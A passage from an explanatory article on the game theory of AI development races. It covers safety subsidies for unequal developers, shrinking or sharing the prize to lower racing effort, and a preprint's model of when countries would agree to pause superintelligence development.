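- When θ is low, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the weaker developer. Both are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.
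- When θ is moderately high, it does more good if it goes to the stronger developer, which then feels less pressure and can spend more on safety.
- When θ is higher still, the best choice is to subsidise nobody.

Whether a government should subsidize the more careful developer may depend on how much more careful it is. Jensen and colleagues treat a developer as careful if it believes safety is hard to achieve. With winner-only risk, subsidizing the more careful developer does more good than subsidizing its rival if the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy can lower overall safety.

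Under a second definition, the careful developer is the one that would lose more from a disaster. In many of these cases, subsidizing the less careful developer works better. With an advantage, that developer is under less pressure and spends more on safety, while its careful rival does not sacrifice much safety to catch up. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, the less careful one cuts corners.

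Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and have not proved them. Developers in their model also cannot enter or leave the race. To use the results, a government would need to know θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI, and judge how careful each company really is.

### Shrinking the prize

A smaller prize lowers effort whatever the gap between the companies. If the licence becomes worth half as much to both, total effort in a lottery contest falls from 50 to 25 between equals, and from 37.5 to 18.8 between companies that had valued it at 150 and 50. In the all-pay auction the totals also halve, from 100 to 50 and from 33.3 to 16.7. The council doesn't need to know which company is ahead, or by how much, to lower effort this way.

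Sharing the prize reduces spending only if the shares do not depend on effort. Companies that split the airport route in proportion to their lobbying spend as much as they would in a lottery for the whole route. If each company were instead guaranteed 30 of the route's value of 100, regardless of its spending, they would compete only for the remaining 40 and spend 10 each instead of 25. A pledge to share windfall profits with losers works the same way, because it raises what a loser gets.

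Money is easy to divide, but military or political power is not, and a winner with enough power could refuse to pay. Governments and companies could also revise their view of how much is at stake. Arbel and Tokson think they overestimate the stakes. AI products do not become much more useful as more people use them, so a company that comes first may not keep its customers. Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself might give a more lasting lead, but they doubt it, because hardware and electricity would limit how fast the AI could improve.

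### Would unequal rivals agree to stop?

Governments may not need outside pressure to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every economically relevant field) could serve each country's own interest.

In the model, a country that races and wins loses control of its system 15 per cent of the time. A country that pauses avoids this risk but falls back by 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead. A safe victory is worth 1 and loss of control harms every country by C, so a C of 4 means that losing control is four times as bad as a safe victory is good. The paper's central number is the lowest C at which a country would rather pause than race.

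The next table shows which values of C lead to each outcome, according to the paper's formulas, in a race where the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about who will win.

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
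| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When the countries are level, a joint pause can hold once C is above 1.6, but only if each trusts the other to pause. Without that trust, both race unless C is above 8.9.

As the lead grows, the frontrunner becomes more willing to pause. At a lead of 0.3, twice the ground it would lose by pausing, it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard becomes less willing to pause because racing is its best chance of winning, and it pauses only if C is above 3.9. The paper uses "Subversion" for the outcome in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This outcome is less dangerous than a race between equals. At a lead of 0.3, the laggard wins about 18 per cent of the time, so the risk of losing control is about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race.

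Here a gap between the countries removes the need for trust but makes the laggard the obstacle to a full moratorium. A smaller prize avoids this drawback. If the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds for evenly matched countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, and the laggard's threshold at a lead of 0.3 falls from 3.9 to 2.5. More uncertainty about who will win also makes it easier for evenly matched countries to pause.

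How high governments set C depends on perception. The paper argues that concern is rising and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It acknowledges that public concern does not necessarily change what a government does.

The pause in these formulas is also milder than a ban, because even if both countries pause, one of them still wins, only more slowly and without the risk. The formulas assume that the race ends when somebody wins and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The paper acknowledges that a real loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. A laggard that had refused to pause could then cause a disaster even after the careful frontrunner had won.
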